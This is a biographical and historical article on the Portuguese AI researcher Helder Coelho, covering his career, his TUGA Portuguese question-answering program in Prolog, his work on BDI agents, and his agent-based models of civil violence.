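# Helder Coelho, engineer and professor of artificial intelligence in Portugal

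## Education, posts and honours

Helder Manuel Ferreira Coelho, born in Lisbon on 22 June 1944, is an electrical engineer and retired professor who helped start research on artificial intelligence (AI) in Portugal. He joined the Laboratório Nacional de Engenharia Civil (LNEC), the Portuguese state laboratory for civil engineering, in 1973, received a doctorate from the University of Edinburgh in 1980, and held a chair at the Faculty of Sciences of the University of Lisbon from 1995 to 2014. The University of Lisbon (2017) called him a pioneer of AI in Portugal in its biography for his emeritus ceremony. His publisher, IST Press, names him in its author note, *Helder Coelho*, as one of the founders in Portugal of both AI and complexity science, the study of systems whose overall behaviour arises from many interacting parts.

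His claim to be a founder rests mainly on the small AI group at LNEC, where he worked with Luís Moniz Pereira and took over as leader in 1978. Coelho and the university both date the group to 1973. João Pavão Martins, who learned AI in the group, dates it to 1975, with Fernando Pereira as a third member, in his history of AI in Portugal, published with Cortés, Bugarín and Barrué (2024) in *The Workshop on the History of Artificial Intelligence in Europe*. Martins agrees that Coelho joined Moniz Pereira at LNEC in 1973, so the accounts differ mostly on whether the two of them already counted as a group. Coelho was also a founding member of APPIA, the Portuguese association for AI, in 1984.

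The group first used logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules from which the computer derives answers. Prolog is the best-known language of this kind. Alain Colmerauer introduced it at Marseille in 1972, building on Robert Kowalski's idea of logic programming, as Damas and Filgueiras recount in a chapter on Prolog projects in Portugal. Its rules are Horn clauses, statements with a single conclusion and any number of conditions, such as "X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of Z and Z is a parent of Y". Given that rule and a list of parents, a Prolog system can find the grandparents without the programmer specifying how to search. Coelho later worked on artificial agents, programs that perceive their surroundings, choose among actions and act towards goals.

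Damas and Filgueiras write that Prolog was very important to the growth of Portuguese AI, and that university teachers did most of the research, fitting it around lecturing and administration. Coelho, by contrast, spent about two decades in state laboratories before he became a full-time professor.

### The sources for his career

Most of the dates come from Coelho himself. He keeps a short CV on his department's website (Coelho, *Curriculum Vitae*), and much of the same English text appears on the faculty's profile page (University of Lisbon, *Hélder Coelho*), so agreement between the two pages does not independently confirm the dates. The publisher's note and the biography on a faculty poster for a talk he gave (University of Lisbon, *Anda Tudo à Volta da Inteligência*, 2016) are similar, and authors and speakers usually supply such notes themselves.

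Martins knew Coelho from the mid-1970s, and his account of how students found their way to LNEC is first-hand. His biographical entry on Coelho is less independent, because some of its sentences, including the one on the start of Coelho's research career, follow Coelho's CV almost word for word. Martins also misapplies a figure he borrowed from Coelho. On his University of Lisbon page, Coelho counts 16 years at LNEC, starting in 1973. Martins writes that Coelho became principal investigator there in 1983 and applies the sixteen years to his coordination of research projects. Read literally, this would keep Coelho at the laboratory until 1999, but Martins also says he left in 1990. Martins places Coelho's emeritus title in a "Faculty of Science and Technology" of the University of Lisbon, but the faculty of that name is at the New University of Lisbon, a different university.

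A date that appears in both Coelho's CV and Martins's chapter probably comes from a single source. This does not make the chronology doubtful, because Coelho had no evident reason to misdate his jobs, and colleagues and employers could have corrected him.

### Training and early hardware work

Coelho studied from 1961 to 1968 at Instituto Superior Técnico, the engineering school of what was then the Technical University of Lisbon. IST Press gives both years and calls him an electronics engineer, while his own CV lists a degree in electrical engineering and only the year of graduation.

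António Gouvêa Portela (1918–2011), a professor at the school, had set up a Center for Cybernetics Studies there in the mid-1960s. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and Martins traces the origin of Portuguese AI to this centre. Moniz Pereira was a member as an engineering student and went on to a doctorate in cybernetics at Brunel University in England. Coelho joined in the late 1960s. On Thursday evenings, Portela also gathered undergraduates in the basement of his house to read material outside the curriculum and prepare them for doctorates. He invited Martins and another student, Ernesto Morgado, in 1973. Two years later Portela presented a paper on perceptrons, an early type of artificial neural network, and saw that the two were keen. He suggested an internship at LNEC with Moniz Pereira and Coelho, his former students, who had begun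 to run the group there.

What Portela taught Coelho in particular is harder to establish. On his University of Lisbon page, Coelho names Moniz Pereira, Bernard Meltzer, Kowalski and Colmerauer as the four people who guided his study of AI, but not Portela. In *A Última Lição* ("The Last Lesson"), Coelho (2014) dates his start in AI to 1970, when he studied under Moniz Pereira's direction and from textbooks by Slagle and Nilsson. He cites both books with the year 1971, so either the start or the reading came slightly later than he remembers. Portela probably provided the setting and the encouragement, while Moniz Pereira, a contemporary, taught him AI. Coelho has certainly treated his debt to Portela as real. He and João Caraça edited *Power, Leadership and Complexity*, a volume in Portela's memory, and he contributed a personal testimony to a 2017 book on Portela's legacy.

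In the preface to *A Última Lição*, Coelho lists what he designed and built in almost fifty years of public service. The earliest items are all hardware, unrelated to AI. He designed a laboratory for electrical measurements for the CTT, the postal and telephone service. For the LFEN, the state laboratory for nuclear physics and engineering, he built an interface between a PDP-15 computer and instruments for nuclear physics measurements. Such an interface turns an instrument's electrical signals into numbers the computer can store and process. He also built digital clocks for the LFEN and for LNEC in Luanda, the capital of Angola, which was a Portuguese colony until 1975.

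Coelho does not date these projects, but he worked at the LFEN from 1968 to 1973, and Digital Equipment Corporation began selling the PDP-15 in 1970, so the interface must date from about 1970 to 1973. The same preface lists more employers than his short CV, adding the CTT, the University of Luanda and Instituto Superior Técnico. He does not say when he worked at any of the three or in what post, and the back cover of the same book leaves out the CTT and Luanda. The only source for this period is his own account, given some forty years later, when he was retiring. The details are modest and specific, though, so he is unlikely to have invented them.

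### From LNEC to the university

Coelho moved to LNEC in 1973 as a research assistant. In 1980 he received the laboratory's own degree of specialist in informatics, under Moniz Pereira, and his Edinburgh doctorate in AI. The New University of Lisbon recognised the doctorate in 1981 as equivalent to its own in informatics engineering. At the Technical University of Lisbon in 1988, he passed the *agregação* in mathematics, an examination that Portuguese academics take after the doctorate to qualify for a full professorship.

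Coelho was teaching well before he left the laboratory. According to Martins, he was an invited assistant professor of AI at the Faculty of Sciences from 1981 to 1983 and an associate professor at ISEG, the Lisbon school of economics and management, from 1985 to 1989. At ISEG he helped found the mathematics department in 1986, ran the computing courses for undergraduates in economics and management, and taught AI and knowledge systems to master's students. Martins probably took these details from the longer academic CV that Coelho also put online, since Martins was building up AI at a different school in those years.

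In 1990 Coelho left LNEC, became full professor at ISEG, and joined INESC, a research institute for computing and systems engineering, as a project head to set up an AI team. At ISEG he took charge of a course on the fundamentals of AI in the degree in mathematics applied to economics and management, and founded a group for information technologies and sciences. At INESC he worked on projects under ESPRIT, the European Community's research programme in information technology, and on exchanges with AI groups in Birmingham, Rome, Madrid, France, São Paulo and Rio Grande do Sul.

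In August 1995, Coelho moved to the chair at the Faculty of Sciences, where he set up the research units in which he and his students did most of their work on agents.

Coelho reached the age limit for Portuguese professors, seventy, in June 2014. He wrote the last lecture customary for a retiring professor as a small book and published it himself, explaining that he preferred to avoid display and keep some privacy. He adds, without elaborating, that the retirement ceremony for which he had planned it took place at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil, not in Lisbon. According to the programme *Professores Eméritos* (2017), the University of Lisbon honoured Coelho and the statistician Ivette Gomes as emeritus professors at a ceremony on 25 September 2017, with the director of the Faculty of Sciences among the speakers.

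### Where he became full professor in 1990

Ciência Vitae, the Portuguese national registry of researchers' CVs, contradicts this sequence. It lists Coelho as full professor at the Faculty of Sciences from 1990 to the present and does not mention ISEG. Martins places him at ISEG in 1990 and not at the Faculty of Sciences until 1995.

The registry's start date for the Faculty of Sciences chair is almost certainly wrong. Coelho gives August 1995 on his own pages, and the University of Lisbon, his employer, also gives 1995. The registry also lists the post as current, although Coelho retired in 2014. Its publication list for him includes a paper on bone tissue and another on self-confidence in Brazilian professional footballers, both by other people with "Helder" or "Coelho" in their names. An automatic import presumably added them.

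The mistake may have arisen from a university merger. ISEG belonged to the Technical University of Lisbon, which merged with the University of Lisbon in 2013. After that, "full professor, University of Lisbon, since 1990" was a fair description of Coelho's career, and whoever filled in the form may simply have added the faculty from which he retired. This is a guess, but the registry similarly combines two facts in the entry for his doctorate, which it places at the New University of Lisbon in 1980. Edinburgh awarded the degree that year, and the New University granted the equivalence a year later. Coelho was most likely a full professor at ISEG from 1990 and at the Faculty of Sciences from 1995, though Martins is the only source who gives both the school and the year for the ISEG post.

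### Honours and professional offices

The Portuguese Academy of Engineering elected Coelho a member in 1999 (in December, according to the University of Lisbon poster). The date comes from his own biographical notes.

His other main honour is better supported, and is the only one for which there is a document from the time by the body that awarded it. In 2002 he became a fellow of ECCAI, the European Coordinating Committee for Artificial Intelligence, a federation of national AI societies now called EurAI. The minutes of its general assembly in Lyon on 23 July 2002, ECCAI (2002), list twelve new fellows chosen by a selection panel, including Coelho, who appears under APPIA as a professor at the University of Lisbon. All twelve were cited for outstanding contributions over many years to the European AI community. The fellowship is uncommon in Portugal. When João Gama of Porto received it in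 2020, his institute, INESC TEC, counted only five other Portuguese fellows.

Four tributes followed between 2010 and 2016, and Martins lists them all:

- The Brazilian AI community honoured him in 2010 at its national conference, SBIA.
- The Latin American AI community did so the same year at IBERAMIA, the Ibero-American AI conference.
- APPIA honoured him in 2013 at its own conference, EPIA.
- The Federal University of Bahia included him in the celebration of its seventieth anniversary in 2016.

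Coelho confirms two of these tributes and gives their occasions. SBIA was marking thirty years of AI in Brazil, and EPIA, held in 2013 at Angra do Heroísmo in the Azores, was marking forty years of AI in Portugal. The national association was therefore using the same founding date as Coelho, 1973. The University of Lisbon also mentions the SBIA tribute and attributes it to his part in developing AI in Brazil. The tributes are good evidence of gratitude but weaker evidence of scientific standing than the ECCAI fellowship, since at least two came from bodies he had helped to found or run. He was a founding member of APPIA, and he chaired IBERAMIA's executive board from 1996 until the year it honoured him.

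That chairmanship was his longest professional office. He was also programme chair of the IBERAMIA conference in 1998, and he co-chaired the programme of the joint SBIA and IBERAMIA meetings of 2000 and 2006 with the Brazilian researcher Jaime Sichman. In 2010 he was conference chair of ECAI, the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, in Lisbon. At IFIP, the international federation of computing societies, he represented Portugal on the technical committee for AI and chaired its working group on agents. He has been an editor of two journals, the *International Journal of Artificial Intelligence* and Springer's *Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, and from 2008 to 2016 he served on the programme committee of AAMAS, the main international conference on agents. Coelho's own CV is the source for nearly all of these offices, but the names of conference chairs and journal editors are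 published, so a false claim would be easy to catch.

Coelho was the first president of the Institute of Complexity Sciences in Lisbon, from 2004 to 2008 according to his CV, or to 2007 according to IST Press and Martins.

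## The doctorate and the programs built at LNEC

### An AI group in a civil engineering laboratory

Luís Moniz Pereira brought AI to LNEC from Edinburgh. He had translated a book by the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask into Portuguese, and Pask liked the translation enough to invite him to study in England. In 1973, between submitting and defending his doctoral thesis, Moniz Pereira took a research fellowship at the University of Edinburgh's Department of Computational Logic. There he took up Prolog, which he worked on for most of his later career, as Martins recounts in the volume by Cortés and colleagues. He then went to LNEC, where Coelho joined him.

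LNEC, a state laboratory, had practical advantages for this work over most Portuguese universities, which had no computer science degree or AI research even in the mid-1980s. The laboratory had an informatics division and a computing centre with a DEC-10, a large machine that many people could use at once. Coelho counts helping to organise the division and the centre among his achievements. Edinburgh also had a DEC-10, so the same programs could run in both places. From 1975 Fernando Pereira, a recent mathematics graduate, worked with Moniz Pereira at LNEC on one of the earliest versions of Prolog for the DEC-10, in close contact with David H. D. Warren at Edinburgh. In 1978 Moniz Pereira left for the New University of Lisbon, which was starting Portugal's first computer science degree, and Coelho took over the group.

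Coelho's founding date of 1973 is fair for a collaboration between two people, though Martins puts the Edinburgh fellowship in the same year, so they can have had only a few months together before it ended. Coelho's doctoral thesis, *Program Conversing in Portuguese Providing a Library Service* (1979), cites no LNEC work on AI from before 1976. A thesis bibliography is selective, but Martins's date of 1975 is better for a research group.

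Moniz Pereira deserves the larger share of the credit. He had the training, the Edinburgh contacts and the programming language, and Coelho thanks him in the thesis for introducing him to AI and for many hours of argument. In his retirement book, Coelho also says that he created AI at LNEC "in collaboration". In an interview with Morais (2015), *José Morais entrevista Luís Moniz Pereira*, Moniz Pereira did not mention LNEC and said that he had set up the country's first AI research centre at the New University in 1984. This is compatible with Coelho's account, since Martins describes the LNEC group as informal.

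In the same interview Moniz Pereira, APPIA's first president, dated the association to 1983. Martins credits him with the initiative but gives the year as 1984. The founders may have agreed to form the association in 1983 and registered it in 1984, though this is a guess. APPIA held its first conference in 1985 and its first advanced school in 1988, and Coelho says he helped to launch both.

### The Edinburgh thesis

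The University of Edinburgh's archive lists the thesis as *Program conversing in Portugese providing a library service* (with "Portuguese" misspelt) and dates it 1979, the year before Coelho received the degree. Ciência Vitae places the doctorate at the New University of Lisbon but gives the same title, which confirms that there was only one thesis.

Coelho's acknowledgements largely settle that Warren supervised his doctorate. He calls Warren his "close supervisor and thesis advisor", who taught him how to conduct the research and encouraged him over three years. He calls Moniz Pereira a friend. The University of Lisbon page also names Warren as the doctoral supervisor, and names Moniz Pereira only as supervisor for the LNEC specialist degree. Martins, however, names both men as supervisors of the doctorate and puts Coelho first in his list of Moniz Pereira's doctoral students. Martins may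 have confused the two degrees or meant to recognise what Moniz Pereira did in practice.

Coelho did much of the work in Lisbon, in LNEC's informatics department. He thanks the department's head and two colleagues who took over some of his duties. A grant from INVOTAN, a Portuguese body that funded research under NATO's science programme, paid his university fees and supported him during what he calls his "periods" in Edinburgh, which suggests that he made several visits rather than living there for three years. He does not say how long these periods lasted.

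### TUGA: from a Portuguese sentence to an answer

The thesis describes TUGA, a program that answered questions typed in Portuguese about a small library of AI publications. The library held 21 books and 25 papers, organized under a tree of 42 subject categories. Coelho wanted to speed up the routine library work of finding old documents and classifying new ones.

The project began in Marseille in 1977, in discussions with Alain Colmerauer and Veronica Dahl. Colmerauer had worked out a method for translating sentences into logic, and Dahl had used it in a Prolog program that answered questions in Spanish about personnel records. Coelho modified the text of Dahl's program. The contributions he claimed were the adaptation to Portuguese, the handling of whole dialogues, a new way of evaluating the logical formulas, and the library service.

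TUGA first split a sentence into a list of words and checked each against a dictionary of about 400 entries. If a word was missing, the program prompted the user to say whether it was a typing mistake or a proper noun, which the program could then add. TUGA then analysed the sentence using a grammar that Coelho wrote as a *definite clause grammar*, in which the grammar rules are also Prolog rules. Under one rule, a sentence runs from point S0 to point S if a noun phrase runs from S0 to S1, a verb from S1 to S2, and the verb's complements from S2 to S. Prolog analyses a sentence by trying to prove that it fits the rules, and builds the logical formula during the proof.

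Colmerauer's method treats articles and words such as "each" as quantifiers, which state how many things a claim covers. Coelho gives the example "Hewitt writes a book for each publisher", which becomes:

```prolog
each(P, publisher(P),
     a(B, book(B), writes_for(hewitt, B, P)))
```

This means that for each publisher P, there is a book B that Hewitt writes for P. The order matters because, if "a book" were on the outside, the formula would mean that Hewitt writes one book for all the publishers. When a verb has two complements, Colmerauer's rule puts the last one on the outside.

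The grammar needed some rules specific to Portuguese. It had to translate "Nilsson não tem nenhum livreiro" (literally "Nilsson does not have no publisher") with only one logical negation. Speakers also often leave out the verb "to be", as in "Qual o autor?" ("Who the author?").

The last step was to test the formula against the data and print an answer. The following illustration adapts a simplified English example from the thesis. Each fact gives a book's author, number, title, publisher and year.

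```prolog
book(hodges, 1, logic, penguin, 1977).
book(bartlett, 2, remembering, cambridge, 1932).
book(culicover, 3, syntax, academic, 1977).

is_published_by(Author, Publisher) :-
    book(Author, _, _, Publisher, _).

?- is_published_by(hodges, penguin).
```

In the question "Does Hodges write for Penguin?", the grammar identifies "Hodges" as the subject and "Penguin" as the noun after "for". The dictionary entry for "writes" connects these two roles to the relation `is_published_by`, which gives the query on the last line. Prolog matches the query to the rule, setting Author to `hodges` and Publisher to `penguin`, then looks for a book with both values. The underscores stand for irrelevant details. The first fact fits, so the answer is yes. If the question were about Cambridge, no fact would fit and the answer would be no. With a variable in place of `hodges`, the same rule finds everyone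 who writes for Penguin.

In this scheme, "no" means only that the program found no proof in its own data. In one of Coelho's sample dialogues, a user asks whether Michie is an author. TUGA asks what kind of word "Michie" is, then answers no. Donald Michie had founded AI research at Edinburgh and published widely, but none of the 46 documents was his.

TUGA also had a third truth value, "undefined", mainly to handle the word "the". A statement about "the paper" is true or false only if exactly one paper fits the description. If a user asked "Who is the author of the paper?" when no paper was under discussion, the program replied that the question was undefined.

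### Dialogue and classification

Dahl's program handled isolated questions. Coelho added a second grammar for conversations, with rules for openings, interruptions, changes of subject and endings. His program numbered each contribution and recorded who had made it, so a user could stop classifying a document to ask for the title of a book by Nilsson, then resume at the same point. *A Formalism for the Structural Analysis of Dialogues* (Coelho, 1982) presented the conversation grammar separately to computational linguists, and the journal article *Man-machine communication in Portuguese* (Coelho, 1982) described the library system.

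TUGA classified a new document using the works that the document cited. The user entered up to three of them, and the program collected the categories under which they were filed, removed duplicates and any category that included another on the list, and proposed the rest. For Sacerdoti's *A Structure for Plans and Behaviour*, a book on planning, the user entered three references already in the collection. TUGA proposed natural language systems, formal languages, and the modelling and representation of knowledge, and the user kept only the last. The method therefore needed a user who already understood the document. TUGA also could not propose any categories if the collection held none of the cited works.

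### Tests and failures

Coelho compared the time TUGA took to analyse a sentence with figures for LSNLIS, William Woods's system for answering English questions about rock samples from the Moon. On five pairs of questions, TUGA took 36 to 56 milliseconds and LSNLIS took 175 to 275. TUGA ran on a computer nearly twice as fast, but even allowing for that, it was two to three and a half times quicker. This is weak evidence for Coelho's method because the paired questions were only superficially alike ("How many breccias contain olivine?" against "How many authors write for Elsevier?"). LSNLIS also covered a wider range of language, and Coelho acknowledged that its analysis of meaning was more complex.

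His sample answers are more informative because he printed failures along with successes. TUGA could answer "Foi escrito o livro pelo Fikes?" ("Was the book written by Fikes?") but did not understand "Foi o livro escrito pelo Back?", which differs in word order and in the author's name. It accepted a question beginning "Do you know any classification for" but rejected one beginning "Do you know any title for". It also disagreed with the statement that each book has an author. Coelho reports no success rate and no trial with a set group of users, so the samples show what kinds of mistakes TUGA made but not how often.

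Coelho acknowledged that TUGA could not work out what a pronoun referred to, that its logic had no general definition of "or", and that it had no proper way to return "I don't know" as an answer. He was experimenting with a remedy for cases such as an author whose publisher certainly existed but was missing from the data.

In *A Última Lição*, Coelho describes TUGA's grammar as the first computational grammar of Portuguese, written to make interfaces possible. In his 1979 thesis, he wrote more cautiously that nobody had used Portuguese in such a practical application before, and he cited a computer model of Portuguese grammar that Machado-Holsti had published in 1976. TUGA's grammar was plausibly the first used in a working question-answering program, but the earlier model contradicts the broader claim.

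It is harder to establish how much anyone used TUGA. Martins writes that Coelho applied his work to improve LNEC's library. In the thesis, Coelho reports that secondary schools had used TUGA in teaching logic, and that readers at the LNEC library's terminal could consult civil engineering legislation in Portuguese. Two university students had built the legislation system with TUGA's grammar and their own dictionary and data. Coelho says only that the AI library service could be useful "if developed", which suggests that it was still a prototype. The thesis contains a full listing of the program, enough for a specialist to check how it worked, but Coelho gives no figures for the schools, pupils or library readers who used these systems.

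### The geometry prover and the Prolog books

Coelho's first substantial Prolog program was GEOM, which proved theorems in plane geometry and predated TUGA. He and Moniz Pereira reported on it at LNEC in 1976, and their report was one of the papers in TUGA's collection. They published a full, 62-page account in the *Journal of Automated Reasoning* in 1986.

Geometry suits Prolog because the language searches backwards from what it has to prove. To show that two line segments are equal, for example, a Prolog program can look for two triangles that contain them and try to prove the triangles congruent. That leaves smaller goals, such as showing that an angle in one triangle equals an angle in the other, which are either given in the problem or need their own proof. If one choice of triangles fails, Prolog goes back and tries another. But equality works in both directions, so a simple program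 can try to prove that AB equals CD by proving that CD equals AB, then reverse the goal again, and repeat those two steps forever. A practical prover therefore needs some control over the search as well as the rules of geometry.

Coelho also taught Prolog through books. He wrote *How to Solve It with Prolog* with Moniz Pereira and José Carlos Cotta, and LNEC published it in 1979. Cotta worked on the legislation system and completed a doctorate under Coelho in 1986. Coelho and Cotta (1988) wrote *Prolog by example* for an international readership, as a guide to learning, teaching and using the language. Springer promoted the book by arguing that Prolog could solve the "software crisis", the chronic difficulty of producing large programs on time and without errors, because a programmer states the result and leaves the steps to the computer. That was too hopeful, and conventional languages remained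 dominant. The two books probably made Coelho more widely known than TUGA did, since readers needed only a Prolog system to use them, while TUGA required a terminal at LNEC.

### Fire regulations and intelligent buildings

In the 1980s Coelho's work moved closer to the laboratory's main work when he designed FIRE, an expert system on Portugal's fire regulations. Expert systems apply written rules to questions in a specialist field, and building regulations suit this approach because they already consist largely of conditions and requirements. Coelho says he designed FIRE at LNEC as part of a European project. This was probably "Expert Systems for Building Services", a project in the European Community's SPRINT programme for innovation. The University of Lisbon page says he took an active part in that project.

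He also coordinated work at LNEC on information technology for administrative systems and on intelligent buildings, which use computers to monitor and control services such as heating and lighting. Public investment funds paid for some of this work, and JNICT, then the national research funding board, supported two projects on intelligent buildings. Coelho names INESC and ISEL, a Lisbon engineering school, as partners.

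These projects suited a laboratory that had to justify AI research to civil engineers, but they are much harder to assess than TUGA. Coelho gives FIRE a single line in his retirement book, which is good evidence that he worked on it. He doesn't say how many regulations it covered, how he tested its advice, how well it performed or whether any architect or fire officer consulted it.

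## Research on artificial agents at the University of Lisbon

Coelho began working on agents at LNEC, soon after his doctorate. His first agents were programs that pursued goals using production rules, which specify what a program should do when certain conditions hold. In his retirement book, Coelho credits his doctoral student Gabriel Lopes with forcing him to think about agents instead of systems. He also recalls chairing a debate on agents at the 1988 European AI conference in Munich, which he regards as the start of the subject in Europe. The dblp computer science bibliography lists a two-page text by him on that panel.

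### From beliefs and desires to a plan

With another student, Graça Gaspar, Coelho took up the BDI model, named after beliefs, desires and intentions. The model goes back to a 1987 book in which the philosopher Michael Bratman gave an account of human planning. Computer scientists turned that account into designs for programs. An agent's beliefs are what it takes to be true, its desires are the states it would like to bring about, and its intentions are the desires it has committed itself to pursuing.

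Suppose a program arranges a researcher's travel. It believes that a meeting in Porto starts at ten on Tuesday, that a train from Lisbon arrives at half past nine, and that a flight arrives earlier but costs three times as much. Its desires are to get the researcher to the meeting and to spend little. The program first deliberates, or decides what state to reach. If it settles on getting the researcher to Porto, that becomes its intention. It then reasons from ends to means to produce a plan, such as buying the train ticket and booking a taxi from the station.

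The intention also limits which options the program considers. If someone proposes a lunch in Lisbon on the same Tuesday, the program can reject it at once because it conflicts with the trip. The train and the flight both fit, so the program weighs them using its beliefs and desires. Coelho describes two levels in this process. Existing intentions and plans filter the options, and the program then uses reasons to choose among those that remain. It makes the final choice with a preference rule or a utility function, a formula that scores each option. If the railway cancels the train, the program updates its beliefs and looks for another way to reach Porto before giving up the intention.

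Coelho defends describing a machine in these mental terms when the description gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and helps people understand, repair or improve the machine. He names no source for this test, but John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had published it in almost the same words in 1979.

Coelho objected that BDI covers only practical reasoning, the matching of means to ends, which Newell, Shaw and Simon had already popularised in 1959 with their General Problem Solver. The travel program can find a cheap way to Porto, but the model doesn't explain why saving money should matter more than comfort, or whether missing the meeting would wrong anyone. Coelho wanted agents that could evolve, gain more power or will, and take responsibility for who they are. By 2014 he also wanted them to have consciousness and identity.

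The objection is a fair criticism of the basic model, which takes an agent's desires as given. Coelho nevertheless kept working on BDI. He published on BDI systems with Brazilian colleagues in 1998, and in 2007 on using Bayesian networks, which represent uncertain beliefs as linked probabilities, in BDI deliberation. His case for consciousness is much weaker. He bases it on the neurologist António Damásio's account of the human self and offers no design for a conscious agent.

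### What his students added

In his history of this research, Coelho credits a series of students and colleagues. His publications broadly support the order of events he gives. For most of these designs, however, this report relies on a list of titles and dates, which can show that an experiment took place but not how well it worked.

Milton Corrêa, a Brazilian who finished his doctorate in 1994, led Coelho to study expectations and hopes. Corrêa also proposed describing every mental state by its attributes, its controls and the laws by which it combines with others, and arranging the states in a table modelled on Mendeleev's periodic table. A designer could then, in principle, assemble an agent's mind from the table. If urgency were an attribute, for example, raising the urgency of one desire would make an agent act on it before another. Corrêa and Coelho presented the scheme in 1998 as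 a basis for programming agents and were still refining it in 2010. José Cascalho, another doctoral student, built attributes of this kind into BDI agents between 2005 and 2007 and used them to tune the agents' behaviour.

Luis Botelho introduced emotions into Coelho's research on agents. Their first joint paper on the subject, in 1996, was about emotions that shift an agent's attention, and a 42-page journal article, *Machinery for Artificial Emotions*, followed in 2001. Coelho writes that emotions took him from rationality to outward behaviour and then to choice, and that he also wanted to give agents a private, subjective side. He thinks the work came too early for people to understand it fully. It was early, but others were working on the same problem, and Rosalind Picard's book *Affective Computing* appeared in 1997.

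Luis Antunes, who received his doctorate in 2001, worked on how agents use values to make choices. He and Coelho first published their design, called BVG for beliefs, values and goals, in 1999. In BVG, the agent assesses a goal against several values, such as cost, comfort and punctuality for the trip to Porto, before it chooses, whereas a conventional utility function reduces everything to one score from the start. In 2002 Antunes and Coelho tried the design on Robert Axelrod's tribute model, a simulation in which states demand payment from their neighbours under threat of war. Antunes later simulated taxpayers who decide whether to comply or to collude in evasion, again with Coelho as a co-author.

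Helder Coelho associates his research on will and power with Francisco Coelho, who finished his doctorate in 2006. The ideas came from the Italian researcher Cristiano Castelfranchi, who explained power through dependence, so that an agent has power over another that needs its help to reach a goal. Helder Coelho saw this as an alternative to game theory for explaining choices. The two Coelhos published a proposal in 2003, an experimental paper in 2005 and a journal article in 2009. But Helder Coelho had already written about power in 2000 with José Castro Caldas, whom he credits only with turning his attention to choice. His interest in power was therefore somewhat older than his account of Francisco Coelho's influence suggests.

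Morality came last, a step Coelho attributes to the Brazilian researcher Antônio Carlos da Rocha Costa and to Paulo Trigo, a former doctoral student. In his view, moral thinking is ordinary thinking in a social setting. People think in order to act, and they think morally when their actions affect others who may punish them for bad conduct. Morality then regulates an agent's behaviour towards other agents, much as rules of the road regulate drivers. This account explains why an agent would conform, but it is less helpful for an agent that could do wrong without penalty.

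The three men published *Moral Minds as Multiple-Layer Organizations* in 2010 and a book chapter on morality and interaction in 2014. Coelho also worked with Costa and other Brazilians on simulations of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. These simulations were probably the closest he came in these years to an experiment on moral conduct. The wider theory remained a proposal, and Coelho wrote in 2014 that there was still no convincing theory of morality.

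### When a citizen joins a protest

Coelho built models of civil violence with Carlos Lemos, a doctoral student funded by Portugal's military staff college, and Rui Lopes of ISCTE, a Lisbon university. Lopes was Lemos's main adviser and Coelho his co-adviser. The three extended a model that the American social scientist Joshua Epstein presented with Steinbruner and Parker in *Modeling Civil Violence* (2001). It is an agent-based simulation, in which many simple agents follow rules and the researcher observes the overall result. Citizens and police move around a grid. At each step, citizens decide whether to rebel, and police arrest rebels they can see.

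Lemos, Lopes and Coelho (2014), in *An Agent-Based Model of Civil Violence with Imprisonment Delay and Legitimacy Feedback*, use Epstein's rule for that decision:

```
G = H × (1 − L)
P = 1 − exp(−k × C / (A + 1))
N = R × P
Rebel if G − N > T
```

Grievance, G, depends on the citizen's hardship, H, and the government's legitimacy, L. The citizen estimates the chance of arrest, P, from the number of police, C, and other active rebels, A, in view. The extra 1 is the citizen, who counts as a rebel in the estimate. The perceived risk, N, is P times the citizen's aversion to risk, R. Epstein usually sets the constant k to 2.3 and the constant threshold, T, to 0.1.

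For example, a citizen with a hardship of 0.8 and a risk aversion of 0.5 sees two police officers and three rebels. The ratio C / (A + 1) is 0.5, so P is 0.68 and N is 0.34. At a legitimacy of 0.82, the value used in the simulations, grievance is 0.144, which is below N, and the citizen stays quiet. If legitimacy falls to 0.40, grievance rises to 0.48. This exceeds N by 0.14, so the citizen joins the rebels.

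There is a complication. The 2014 paper describes a sudden drop in P from 90% to zero once rebels match the police in number, but the formula above falls smoothly. Lemos (2016), in *On Agent-Based Modelling of Large Scale Conflict Against a Central Authority*, his doctoral thesis, gives a version by Uri Wilensky that rounds the ratio down to a whole number. The 2014 model started from Wilensky's program, so it probably used the rounding too. This changes the example:

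| Legitimacy | Grievance | G − N without rounding | G − N with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.144 | −0.198: stays quiet | 0.144: joins |
| 0.40 | 0.480 | 0.138: joins | 0.480: joins |

The ratio of 0.5 is rounded down to zero, and the citizen loses all fear of arrest. Three police officers would leave P at zero, and a fourth would bring it back to 90%. According to the 2014 paper, Epstein's model produces no intermittent bursts of rebellion without such a drop in P. The rounding allows a small local majority to set off a large revolt.

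The rule also limits the size of a revolt. Once fear vanishes, everyone whose grievance exceeds 0.1 rebels. At a legitimacy of 0.82, that is everyone with a hardship above 0.56, or about 44% of citizens, since the model spreads hardship evenly between 0 and 1. At 0.90, nobody rebels. Lemos derived a general relation between legitimacy and the threshold for such bursts, and made the ratio at which fear vanishes adjustable.

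### Legitimacy feedback

In Epstein's model of revolt against a government, unrest does not affect the government's legitimacy. The 2014 paper added this effect. In its model, an arrest began with a fight that held both sides in place, and five media agents moved around looking for fights to photograph. Arrests and photographed fights lowered legitimacy, which then gradually returned to its starting value. For example, at the paper's middle setting for memory, if police arrest 5% of citizens in one step and the media record nothing, legitimacy falls from 0.82 to 0.79. After one step without arrests or photographed fights, it rises to 0.80.

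The simulation ran for 2,500 steps with 1,120 citizens. In Epstein's original version, an average of 42 citizens were in revolt, and bursts of revolt lasted seven steps. Adding one-step fights raised these figures to 86 citizens and 24 steps. Adding legitimacy feedback as well merged the bursts into permanent unrest, with an average of 267 citizens in revolt. Doubling the maximum jail term restored the bursts, and average legitimacy settled at 0.76. When legitimacy recovered most slowly, about 70% of the population ended up in jail. The paper gives one set of averages for each setting and does not report how much repeated runs varied, so the smaller differences mean little, but the change from bursts to permanent unrest is too large to dismiss for that reason.

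In that version the formula always restored legitimacy in calm periods. Lemos, Lopes and Coelho (2016), in *On legitimacy feedback mechanisms in agent-based modeling of civil violence*, tried four other formulas and let citizens either share one view of the government or form their own. For some settings, a long calm with minor outbreaks ended in a sudden mass revolt, after which bursts of violence continued and legitimacy never returned to its initial level. The researchers offer this as an explanation of why apparently stable authoritarian regimes struggle after they repress an unexpected uprising. The model shows that this mechanism could work, but not that it did in any particular country. A model catalogue's entry for the paper lists no available code, so anyone checking the result would probably have to rebuild the program.

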